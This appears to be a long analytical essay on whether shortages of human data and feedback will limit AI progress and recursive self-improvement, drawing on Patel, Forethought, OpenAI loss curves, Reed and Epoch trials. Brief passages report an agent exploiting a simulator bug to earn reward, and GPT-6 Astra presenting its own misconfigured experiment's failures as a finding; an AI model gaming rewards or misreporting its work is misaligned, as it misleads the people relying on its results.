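Go was an easy place to start because when a program plays itself, one side wins every game, even if both sides move at random. Most tasks don't guarantee any successes. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2019) introduced eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where success was rare. In one of them, an agent had to find a bat, pick it up, knock a ball off a stand, pick up the ball, touch it to a sensor, walk through the door that opened and take an apple, and it earned a reward only for taking the apple.

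A beginner with a 1 in 100 chance of getting each of those seven steps right would reach the apple once in 100 trillion attempts, while one with a 1 in 2 chance at each step would reach it once in 128. These odds are an illustration, but the experiment had similar results. On several of the tasks, strong methods never succeeded in tens of billions of steps, and adding human demonstrations made those tasks solvable. The demonstrations worked best as a very small share of the training data, with the rest coming from the agent's own attempts. Agents learned to outperform the human demonstrators and did far better than agents that only imitated the demonstrations.

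So practice may need human examples to get started, even if it doesn't need them at the top. That greatly weakens the argument from rarity, because examples from ordinary competent people are plentiful. DeepMind describes the KGS games used to train the human-trained Go network as amateur games, and pretraining already gives language models some ability at most tasks. The difficulty remains for skills that can't be reached through a series of partial successes, such as using aircraft in StarCraft.

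Attempts also have to be quick. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need almost 8,000 years to play the 29 million that AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. Practice gets around the shortage of examples by producing enormous numbers of them, without making the program learn more from each one. Silver and Sutton accept that this limits how fast AI can improve wherever it depends on physical experience. A new drug still has to go through trials, however good the AI that designed it. They suggest that an agent could learn to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to plan. That would reduce the number of attempts needed, but the agent would still have to learn the predictions from experience. Some feedback is even slower, and Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in an interview how checking the worth of a new mathematical concept can take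 a century.

Finally, the score has to track the goal. In Go, winning is the goal, so a program can score well only by winning. One of Gulcehre and colleagues' agents was rewarded with apples, and with practice it got better at earning them by exploiting a bug in its simulated world instead of doing the task as intended, as every human demonstrator had.

### AI research as something to practise

If AI research itself meets these conditions, AI could practise improving AI. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel stressed how much expert data models need, but by November he thought AI research largely met the conditions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published that month, he predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

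Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had gone in about three years from unreliable addition to proofs of famous open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, which he considers more important than settling one conjecture after another. Patel accepts much of this but argues that AI research has the opposite priorities, so trying out thousands of ideas would have enormous value there even though it would have limited value in mathematics. AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they can get by without a deep theory of why.

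Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented it two years earlier, since several groups had already seen the advantages of its central idea. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring work might have been enough, and AI has plenty of both. Patel also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This shows that AI helps researchers a lot, but not that it can replace the best of them.

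Cindy Wu replied that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before AI can improve on a metric, someone has to define it so that a model can't score well without making real progress. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such metrics is most of the work of building general AI, and that it takes data and well-designed practice tasks.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers can test how well a model predicts text excluded from its training data. They could also measure how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that succeed on narrow measures often prove useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and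 first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

Prediction error on unseen text is hard to game, and so far it seems to have tracked ability quite well. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this error for the company's models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and a steady run of breakthroughs on open mathematical problems appeared at about 0.76. The article cautions that such figures are not comparable, presumably meaning between developers. The later models also had much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, so lower error can't explain all of their improvement.

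The Go experiments suggest where this measure might fail. Among AlphaGo's human-trained networks, small gains in predicting people's moves went with large gains in playing strength. But AlphaGo Zero predicted those moves less well and played far better. Error on human text may therefore be an excellent guide for comparing models that learn by imitation, but may be misleading once a model has found something better than what people do. Patel's other measures don't have that weakness, but they can become less reliable with reuse. If researchers keep choosing methods by their results on the same set of video games, they will eventually favour methods that suit those games.

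A study by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, offers a separate answer to Wu's point about data. They compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law, so an AI that matched those researchers could too. However, the study covers only pretraining, whereas in June Patel was mainly worried about the expert demonstrations that models need afterwards for each profession.

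The cost of each attempt may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of measure. Patel and Han's study used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, and the same number of experiments at $10,000 each would cost $290 billion. An AI trained to do research would have to learn from far fewer attempts than a Go program, or rely on small, cheap experiments whose results still hold when a laboratory trains a large model.

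## The case for one slowdown when human data runs out

Human examples could speed up AI progress while they last without being essential afterwards. Once AI reached roughly the level of the best experts, it would lose this help, and each further improvement would take longer than it would have with the examples. Improvements could still come faster and faster. Forethought defends this view in its September 2026 essay on whether a shortage of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI takes over AI research and finds better training methods at an increasing rate, while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant.

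Forethought divides data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means it needs better demonstrations of skills its data already covers, and a shortage of coverage means it needs data on missing skills, such as running the machines in a factory. Forethought isn't worried about quantity during the explosion, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and because forecasts of the explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, which by definition give the same results from less computation and less data. But much of the past gain in efficiency may have come from better data, and so far people have supplied most of the quality in that data.

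### Extracting data and making it

Forethought's human-quality ceiling is the boundary between data that developers can get from people and data that they have to make. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below it, and a demonstration by a future superintelligence would be above it. Forethought admits that the boundary is vague. It still counts an expert's demonstration as human data after a developer makes simple changes to it, but not after very complicated ones.

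Below the top human level, someone already has the skill a model needs, and the developer only has to extract it. Developers can filter good work from bad. A researcher can record, step by step, how they design an experiment. Developers can also ask a model to rebuild complex existing software, which forces it to learn some of what the original programmers knew.

Beyond the level of the best human experts, there are no human examples to copy, but one way to make better data is to let a model think for a long time. Suppose a model gives a fair answer at once and a better one after an hour. Training on the better answers can teach it to give answers of that quality immediately, and another hour of thought may then produce still better ones. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero did something similar when its network learned from its own searches.

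Developers can also set tasks that nobody can yet do. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so an expert can build a practice task beyond their own ability. If a model succeeds, the record of its attempt is better than anything a person could have written. Experts already build some tasks like this, so Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop at the top of human skill.

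For example, a developer who wanted more hard chess puzzles than people have composed could take positions from a program's games and use a strong engine to keep only those where exactly one move wins. To find the difficult ones, the developer could keep positions where the engine rates the winning move as bad after a quick search but good after a long one. No one has to compose the puzzles, but the engine has to examine many positions that the developer will discard. The method also needs an engine that can reliably identify the winning move, and most fields have no equivalent.

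In all these cases the developer replaces an expert's time with computation. During a software intelligence explosion, this leaves less hardware for researchers' experiments, because the supply of hardware is roughly fixed.

### Slower steps that still get shorter

Suppose that without a data shortage, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. In Forethought's example, the shortage makes each step take 50% longer. The last row below adds a harsher case.

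| Case | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Both steps take 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| First step takes 50% longer, second takes six times as long | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Progress accelerates if the second of two steps takes less time than the first. Once AI is above the top of human skill, developers lack human data for both steps, so Forethought argues that this lack can't slow the second step more than the first. The second step takes a quarter as long as the first, with or without the shortage.

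The "one slowdown" therefore has a lasting effect. In the example, the pace falls by a third, and at every later level of ability it is still a third lower than it would otherwise have been. The months are only an illustration, but Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

The handicap doesn't have to be exactly equal for this to work. Call the lengths of the two steps without a shortage t₁ and t₂, and suppose the shortage multiplies them by h₁ and h₂. Progress still accelerates as long as

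h₂/h₁ < t₁/t₂

Forethought's example starts with very rapid acceleration: t₁/t₂ is 4, so the handicap could almost quadruple between the steps before acceleration stopped. With milder acceleration, a smaller increase would be enough. If the steps would otherwise have taken 4 and 3 months, a 50% delay to the first and a 100% delay to the second would make both last 6 months, ending the acceleration. Someone who expects only mild acceleration therefore has much more reason to worry about a growing handicap.

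### Whether the handicap grows

Human data is equally unavailable at every level above the ceiling, but replacing it may cost more at higher levels. A slightly superhuman answer might take an hour of thought, the next improvement ten hours, and the one after that a hundred. Checking answers could also get harder. Forethought would reply that the original figures of 4 months and 1 month already account for later improvements being harder to find. However, forecasters base such figures on years when developers could get better data from people, so the figures wouldn't include a rising cost of making it. Measuring how quickly the cost of RL rises as developers scale it up would directly help estimate that increase.

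Forethought also describes a model in which reaching the ceiling helps progress. Suppose successive improvements in data quality take 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units of effort as the best human material runs low, while an equally large improvement made from scratch always takes 10. The effort needed for each improvement would rise on the way to the ceiling and then level off. A forecast based on the earlier years would assume that the rise continues, so progress in the later years would accelerate more than expected.

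Forethought thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely than this gradual rise, because extracting data and making it are such different activities. Both versions assume that making data is about equally hard at every level above the ceiling, which is the most doubtful assumption. There is some evidence that the jump may be small. Data in many fields has already been getting closer to the ceiling, and if software progress there hasn't slowed, human data may be easier to replace than the argument implies. Forethought considers this plausible but doesn't measure it.

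A commenter on the essay has a different doubt, and thinks there's a good chance that until AI is about as sample-efficient as people, progress can accelerate only if computing power keeps growing. The commenter's reason is research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The frontier of a field keeps moving, so researchers have to update their taste from a few recent results. An AI that needed thousands of examples to develop taste in a new area would always be behind.

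Forethought's answer depends on AI having very uneven abilities. It places the start of the explosion at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI could reach this point even if it learned less efficiently than people, because it would work faster, know more and run in many copies. People would also keep doing the work where data is scarce. Forethought guesses that AI and people together would provide ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing for the rest, software would improve roughly three times as fast (10^0.5).

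This answers the claim that parity requires human-level sample efficiency, but only partly answers the point about taste. If people have to supply all the taste, they could limit the pace of progress as AI gets faster at everything else. A multiplier of 1.5 can't represent that problem, because the next step might not start until AI learns more efficiently.

Much depends on how soon AI can learn as efficiently as people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects this to happen quickly. Optimists such as Davidson argue that human efficiency proves it is possible, but that barely indicates how long it will take to build. Forethought's essay leaves open whether ordinary training will reach human efficiency, and its case also relies on other routes, such as models that learn from experience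 while they work, training data that AI generates from a little real data, or an entirely new approach.

Forethought is also less confident about the period before the explosion. It thinks data shortages could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human researchers, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that demonstrates research taste. If practice on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, developers may have to build training data for most of the work that AI researchers do. The argument for a single slowdown applies only after they have solved this problem.

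### Inventions without a literature

Even if AI matches the best researchers, it may be worse at using its own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, not just the original paper. When AI invents something equally important, no such literature will exist. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability the paradigm tax, and suggests that AI could fall back below human level at research after changing its methods.

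Discovering an idea is different from understanding it deeply. Forethought gives the example of general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

Forethought thinks that adding an AI's write-up of its invention to the next model's training data would help less than it seems, since a model that needed millions of human examples won't learn much from a handful of papers. AI would have to write a large and varied literature. Text written by AI is also often less effective for training than human text, and purely artificial data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data.

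If AI had to replace the documents people write about new methods, most of the extra work would be running experiments. People who write about a new method have often used it and found out where it fails, so AI would have to try the method in many settings to produce equally useful documents. The amount of writing is unlikely to be the problem, since a million documents of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token training set.

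A company can avoid the tax by not adopting a new method, but then it loses whatever the method would have added. It will adopt methods that are worth having despite the tax, and skip some that would have been worth having without it. Progress slows a little in both cases.

Forethought gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. In its summary, it says every new paradigm arrives without a literature, so each one brings about the same delay. Later it argues that the tax ends once AI has learned to master ideas missing from human data. The second account seems more convincing, because overcoming the delay means improving how AI learns, and that improvement would carry over to the next invention. Eventually AI might be better than people at learning new methods, since nobody has years of experience with a new technique and thousands of copies of a model could practise it in parallel.

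Forethought expects efficient learning methods developed for AI research to work well in other jobs too. The AlphaZero learning method, for example, works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have about 300 years of experience within 4 months. Companies might refuse to share such data, and some jobs have only one person doing them. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

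### What human data has contributed so far

The slowdown at the ceiling of human skill will be larger if AI progress has depended heavily on human data. The supply of ordinary text is already limited. *A Stargate for Data* calls the internet a "one-time subsidy" to AI and estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of useful text. The largest training runs may already use close to that much.

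Developers now pay heavily for better training data. According to press reports cited by Forethought, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour for demonstrations through Project Mercury. At that rate, 100 people working full time would cost about $30 million a year. Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, reportedly reached annual revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, and Surge AI, another data company, about $1 billion.

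Those revenues overstate how much expert work goes into frontier models, because they include the companies' margins, work by non-experts and sales to customers other than AI laboratories. They are good evidence that developers value expert data, but poor evidence of how close that data comes to the top of human skill, because $150 an hour can hire a capable professional but probably not one of the best few people in a field.

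To measure how much data contributes to progress, Patel and Han's study, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of datasets and model-building recipes, using one dataset and one recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each model used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations and was tested on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Updating the recipe over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

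The 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed the dataset and the recipe together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two gains therefore overlap a lot when measured in computation, even though their effects on test scores mostly added up. Data still made the larger difference, but the two figures are not separate shares of the total.

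The study also captures only part of the progress in those years. Anson Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that pretraining software improved threefold a year, or about 700-fold over six years, with a very wide margin of error. Some improvements help only at larger scales, and others mattered because they made training large models possible. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messy text as well as good text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that most software progress may come from better data, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

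Most of Patel and Han's datasets were selected from the same huge collection of web pages. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of the 2025 dataset started with far more of the web and trained a program to pick out text that improves models. This matters for the argument about the ceiling because a fixed collection can be filtered only so far. Patel and Han didn't test expert demonstrations or text written by AI, so the study can't show how well either would replace human data once filtering stops helping.

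Some of the gain may also come from choosing data that suits the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Qwen3, a Chinese model trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 would probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 correctly, but the tests don't cover them. A developer can make this kind of progress without any work from top experts, by training less on material that users don't need.

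### OpenAI's loss figures

If the best human data were running out, we might expect progress in pretraining to slow. OpenAI's published figures for prediction error, measured before RL, show the opposite. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

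Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, log-perplexity or loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", and the test loss is the average over all tokens. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%. OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%.

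*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% of its value each year and now rises by about 17%. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

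The long flat period may be as informative as the acceleration. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. This fits Forethought's claim that a shortage of good internet text held AI back in 2025 while new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

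But the flat period may have had little to do with data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it succeeded, it could use two years of accumulated research and a lot of spare computing power at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and the rate may not last. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is better. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better data and methods.

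The measurements have problems too. OpenAI admits that the test data is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If tokens got longer, each would be harder to predict, which could make the later models look worse than they were. It's unclear whether the published figures correct for this.

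METR's own reason for caution is that two measures of overall capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the same break in trend as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, so a model could be much better at prediction without a matching rise in its test results. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

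Capability can also rise while loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to RL. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't include the effects of RL. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, though Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

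OpenAI tests its models on code from its own software that they hadn't trained on, so falling loss shows that they are getting better at predicting existing code. Skilled programmers may have written that code, but much of any program is routine, and a model can lower its loss by predicting ordinary lines and variable names more reliably. As with predicting professionals' moves in Go, a model doesn't score better for improving on the original. The figures are good evidence that pretraining hasn't stopped improving as high-quality human text gets scarcer, but they can't show whether progress slows above the level of the best programmers, because the test contains no code better than theirs.

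## The case that experts remain the limit where success cannot be checked

A model can't earn credit on OpenAI's test of existing code for improving on the original, and training has a similar weakness wherever an expert has to decide which answer is best. Fixed rules can't settle how good a business plan, a diagnosis or a work of history is the way they settle a game of chess, so a model that learns from experts' marks has little to guide it beyond what experts recognise as good.

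On this view, AI will become far better than people in some fields and stay around expert level in others, depending on the feedback available. Tom Reed argues that the feedback for most work exists only in the outside world, so AI will have to collect it slowly, on the job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that in some tasks trained people already do about as well as anyone can, because the rest depends on chance. Either account could explain why a model stopped improving at expert level. More feedback would help the model improve further if Reed were right about the task, but not if it had reached a limit set by chance.

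### Work that leaves no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks AI that can do AI research would mostly get better at tests, whereas many forecasters expect it to become superhuman at everything else soon after it gains that ability. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target.

Reed's premise is that models become good at what they get to practise. That would explain why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. It would also explain why developers fix failures one at a time. Mechanize, the startup that builds practice tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on one task environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Developers would have less reason to work this way if practice in one field carried over easily to others.

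For most jobs, however, AI has nothing to practise on. People have written a great deal about how to raise money from investors or negotiate with an armed group, but they have left descriptions and advice rather than a record of each step. Programming is unusual because the text programmers write is the work itself. Reed compares training on advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

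This objection goes further than Patel's complaint that models need too much data, because needing a thousandth as many examples doesn't help a learner when there are none. Reed asks how AI would have learned to code if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to work tens of billions of hours to make up for its absence. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work.

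Many jobs do leave some examples, though. Companies keep emails, recorded meetings and successive drafts of documents, and Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more bargaining power than they realise. An AI developer could also build its own factories and pay the workers to wear cameras. Reed accepts that this might happen but counts it as the same slow, expensive involvement in the economy. Forethought expects AI to use such recordings to learn most competitive work within a year, so it disagrees with Reed mainly about speed.

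Simulation is the obvious way to avoid relying on the outside world, but Reed's first doubt is about judging the results. Suppose an AI researcher in a data centre invents a training method meant to make the next model better at winning elections. It can test the new model on simulated elections, but a higher score might only mean that the model has learned the quirks of the simulation. A similar problem already occurs in software. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

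A more speculative doubt, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when millions of them choose what to buy. Even a very powerful simulator couldn't use that information beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. Reed describes spending weeks planning strategies for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finding the plans useless within five minutes of starting.

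Hayek's point doesn't fully support Reed's argument, because experts don't know in advance what customers will want either. To beat them, a model only has to predict this somewhat better than they do, and a simulation that is wrong in many details might be enough for that. But it is still difficult for the developer to find out whether the model's predictions are better.

The objection to simulation is also weaker for physical skills. A simulator for picking up a cup has to get the physics right, which doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, whereas a simulator for negotiation has to predict a person who may change tactics when facing an AI. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation.

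A model that sold things to real customers for long enough could in principle become a better salesperson than any human. Experts become the limit when developers can't wait for outcomes. It might take two years to learn whether a corporate strategy worked, but a consultant can grade the plan in an afternoon. Training on the consultant's grades is faster, but it teaches the model to satisfy the consultant.

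In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan makes a related argument about pace. AI can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write special rules for them. But much of this learning will have to happen inside real organisations doing real work, where data takes time to arrive and people may not want the system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

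The consequences of those mistakes matter too. Narayanan finds research tools more useful than shopping agents because a tool that only writes a report doesn't take costly actions. A shopping agent may need experience to become reliable, but few people will let it spend their money until it is reliable.

In October 2026, Lambert, who writes an AI newsletter, drew much the same line in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train and run AI across many chips. Lambert also finds it reasonable that AI could automate pretraining research in two or three years, at least for network design and the choice of data. Much of this work has measurable targets, such as the tokens each chip processes per second or the cost of an answer.

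Lambert expects this to help AI spread through the economy even if models don't develop valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. In biology and chemistry, models could make many discoveries by connecting small fields whose specialists rarely talk to each other. A model's advantage would come from having read the literature of each field, so it wouldn't need to understand any of them better than the specialists do.

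Lambert is more hopeful than Reed about practice tasks. Many of the tasks AI companies buy are very poor, but the leading companies still get a clear return from them, and Lambert thinks the faults can be fixed. If so, better versions of today's tasks could improve models a good deal before a shortage of real-world feedback holds them back.

### Learning to learn inside a data centre

Reed's argument depends heavily on every field needing its own practice. Cotra suggests an alternative to Narayanan, in which a model trains mostly on games, code and other simulations but learns how to learn, so that it could pick up a messier job from a few examples. AlphaZero's learning method carried over between games, although its trained networks didn't. Cotra's suggestion would give that flexibility to a single model.

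Narayanan agrees that this would count heavily against the speed limit. Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence of this, as would convincing simulations. An agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding would also persuade Narayanan, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because cost barriers tend not to last. When the two spoke, Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone would make agents reliable.

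Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects much faster progress. In a November interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it wouldn't need to know a job before leaving the data centre.

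Managers who join a new company, for example, have no record of how it works, yet they regularly become useful within months. Reed answers that nobody can design an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and that evolution had such problems when it produced the human brain. But a data centre has varied problems too, including unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics. The disagreement is about whether a method that quickly learns all of those would also quickly learn to manage people or close a sale.

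Models have been surprisingly poor at learning from repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, again and again. The researchers also gave models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. According to Epoch AI, models with the guide completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives than models that had played ten games and taken their own notes. This fits Reed's claim that reading about a task does little to teach it.

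Results from a card-based video game, Slay the Spire, are more encouraging for Cotra's suggestion. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models won over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, after struggling to win at all six months earlier. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, while top players win an estimated 85%. Players have written about the game for nearly a decade, so Epoch also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at that setting, compared with about 95% for top players.

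GPT-6 Astra could play a new game reasonably well even though people had not spent years writing about it. But the game is a sequel that resembles the original, so much of what the model knew would have carried over. Both games also show who has won, which makes them easier to learn than most jobs.

Developers can also update a model while people are using it. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, described one example in a podcast covered by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The makers of the coding tool Cursor test a new version of their model about every five hours and release it if it does better. But after hundreds of small updates for one company or task, some training methods make a model lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it causes less of this forgetting but also adds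 little new knowledge. A lasting solution to this problem would weaken Reed's case more than another high test score would.

### Trials on real work

Epoch AI tested models on some of its own work to see how they do on ordinary open-ended tasks. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about the same background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

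In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff marked AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so this score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job.

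Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. All the code in such an experiment could work and the conclusion would still be worthless.

In November Epoch tried again with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of overall capability. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

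Epoch's trials partly support Reed's explanation. The tasks have few public records, and models were weakest where they had to exercise judgement. But the models were held to the standard of a capable employee, which is well below top-human level, and Epoch's staff easily recognised the poor work. These models therefore failed before a shortage of better judges became a problem. The trials also gave each model only one attempt, much like judging a new employee by their first day. To test Reed's explanation directly, Epoch would have to correct a model's work for several months and see how much it improved.

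A headline such as "no model met the standard" can also stay true while models take over more of the work. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Cotra describes the same difficulty with counting the share of live software problems that AI solves. People give AI the problems it can handle, so only problems too hard for it are ever left to count.

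AI agents do worse on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests them on projects from freelance platforms. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in late 2025 and still under 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Epoch tested newer models in November. A Berkeley researcher whose study found low scores on job tasks told The College Fix that models "still lack practical experience", but expected many of the limitations to improve substantially.

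Mollick (2026) is more impressed. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it was close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This judgment excludes dealing with people and most complete jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A model can be good at most of a job's tasks and still fail at the job, because occasional mistakes add up over a long project.

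Mollick also found the remaining weaknesses harder to describe, because they were no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. That could slow training too, since an engineer can build a practice task around a wrong calculation far more easily than around a report that misses the point.

### When nobody can mark the answer

As a model approaches the level of the best humans, fewer people can tell a better answer from a slightly worse one. Two excellent essays may differ in ways that most professional writers wouldn't notice. Anyone can still say which they prefer, but their preference is weaker evidence of which is better.

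Suppose each marker picks the better of two answers 75% of the time. If 13 of them vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each marker is right only 51% of the time, getting the same reliability takes nearly 10,000 votes. A developer might be able to pay for that many votes on a few questions, but there may not be 10,000 people in the world who understand the subject well enough. And if markers are right 49% of the time because they all prefer the same attractive mistake, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

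*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes reliability from validity in school assessment. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Markers would agree almost perfectly on a ten-word spelling test, but the scores would be a poor measure of how well a pupil writes. A panel of experts or AI models could likewise agree about a superhuman answer and all be wrong. Because agreement is easy to measure, it is a tempting target for training.

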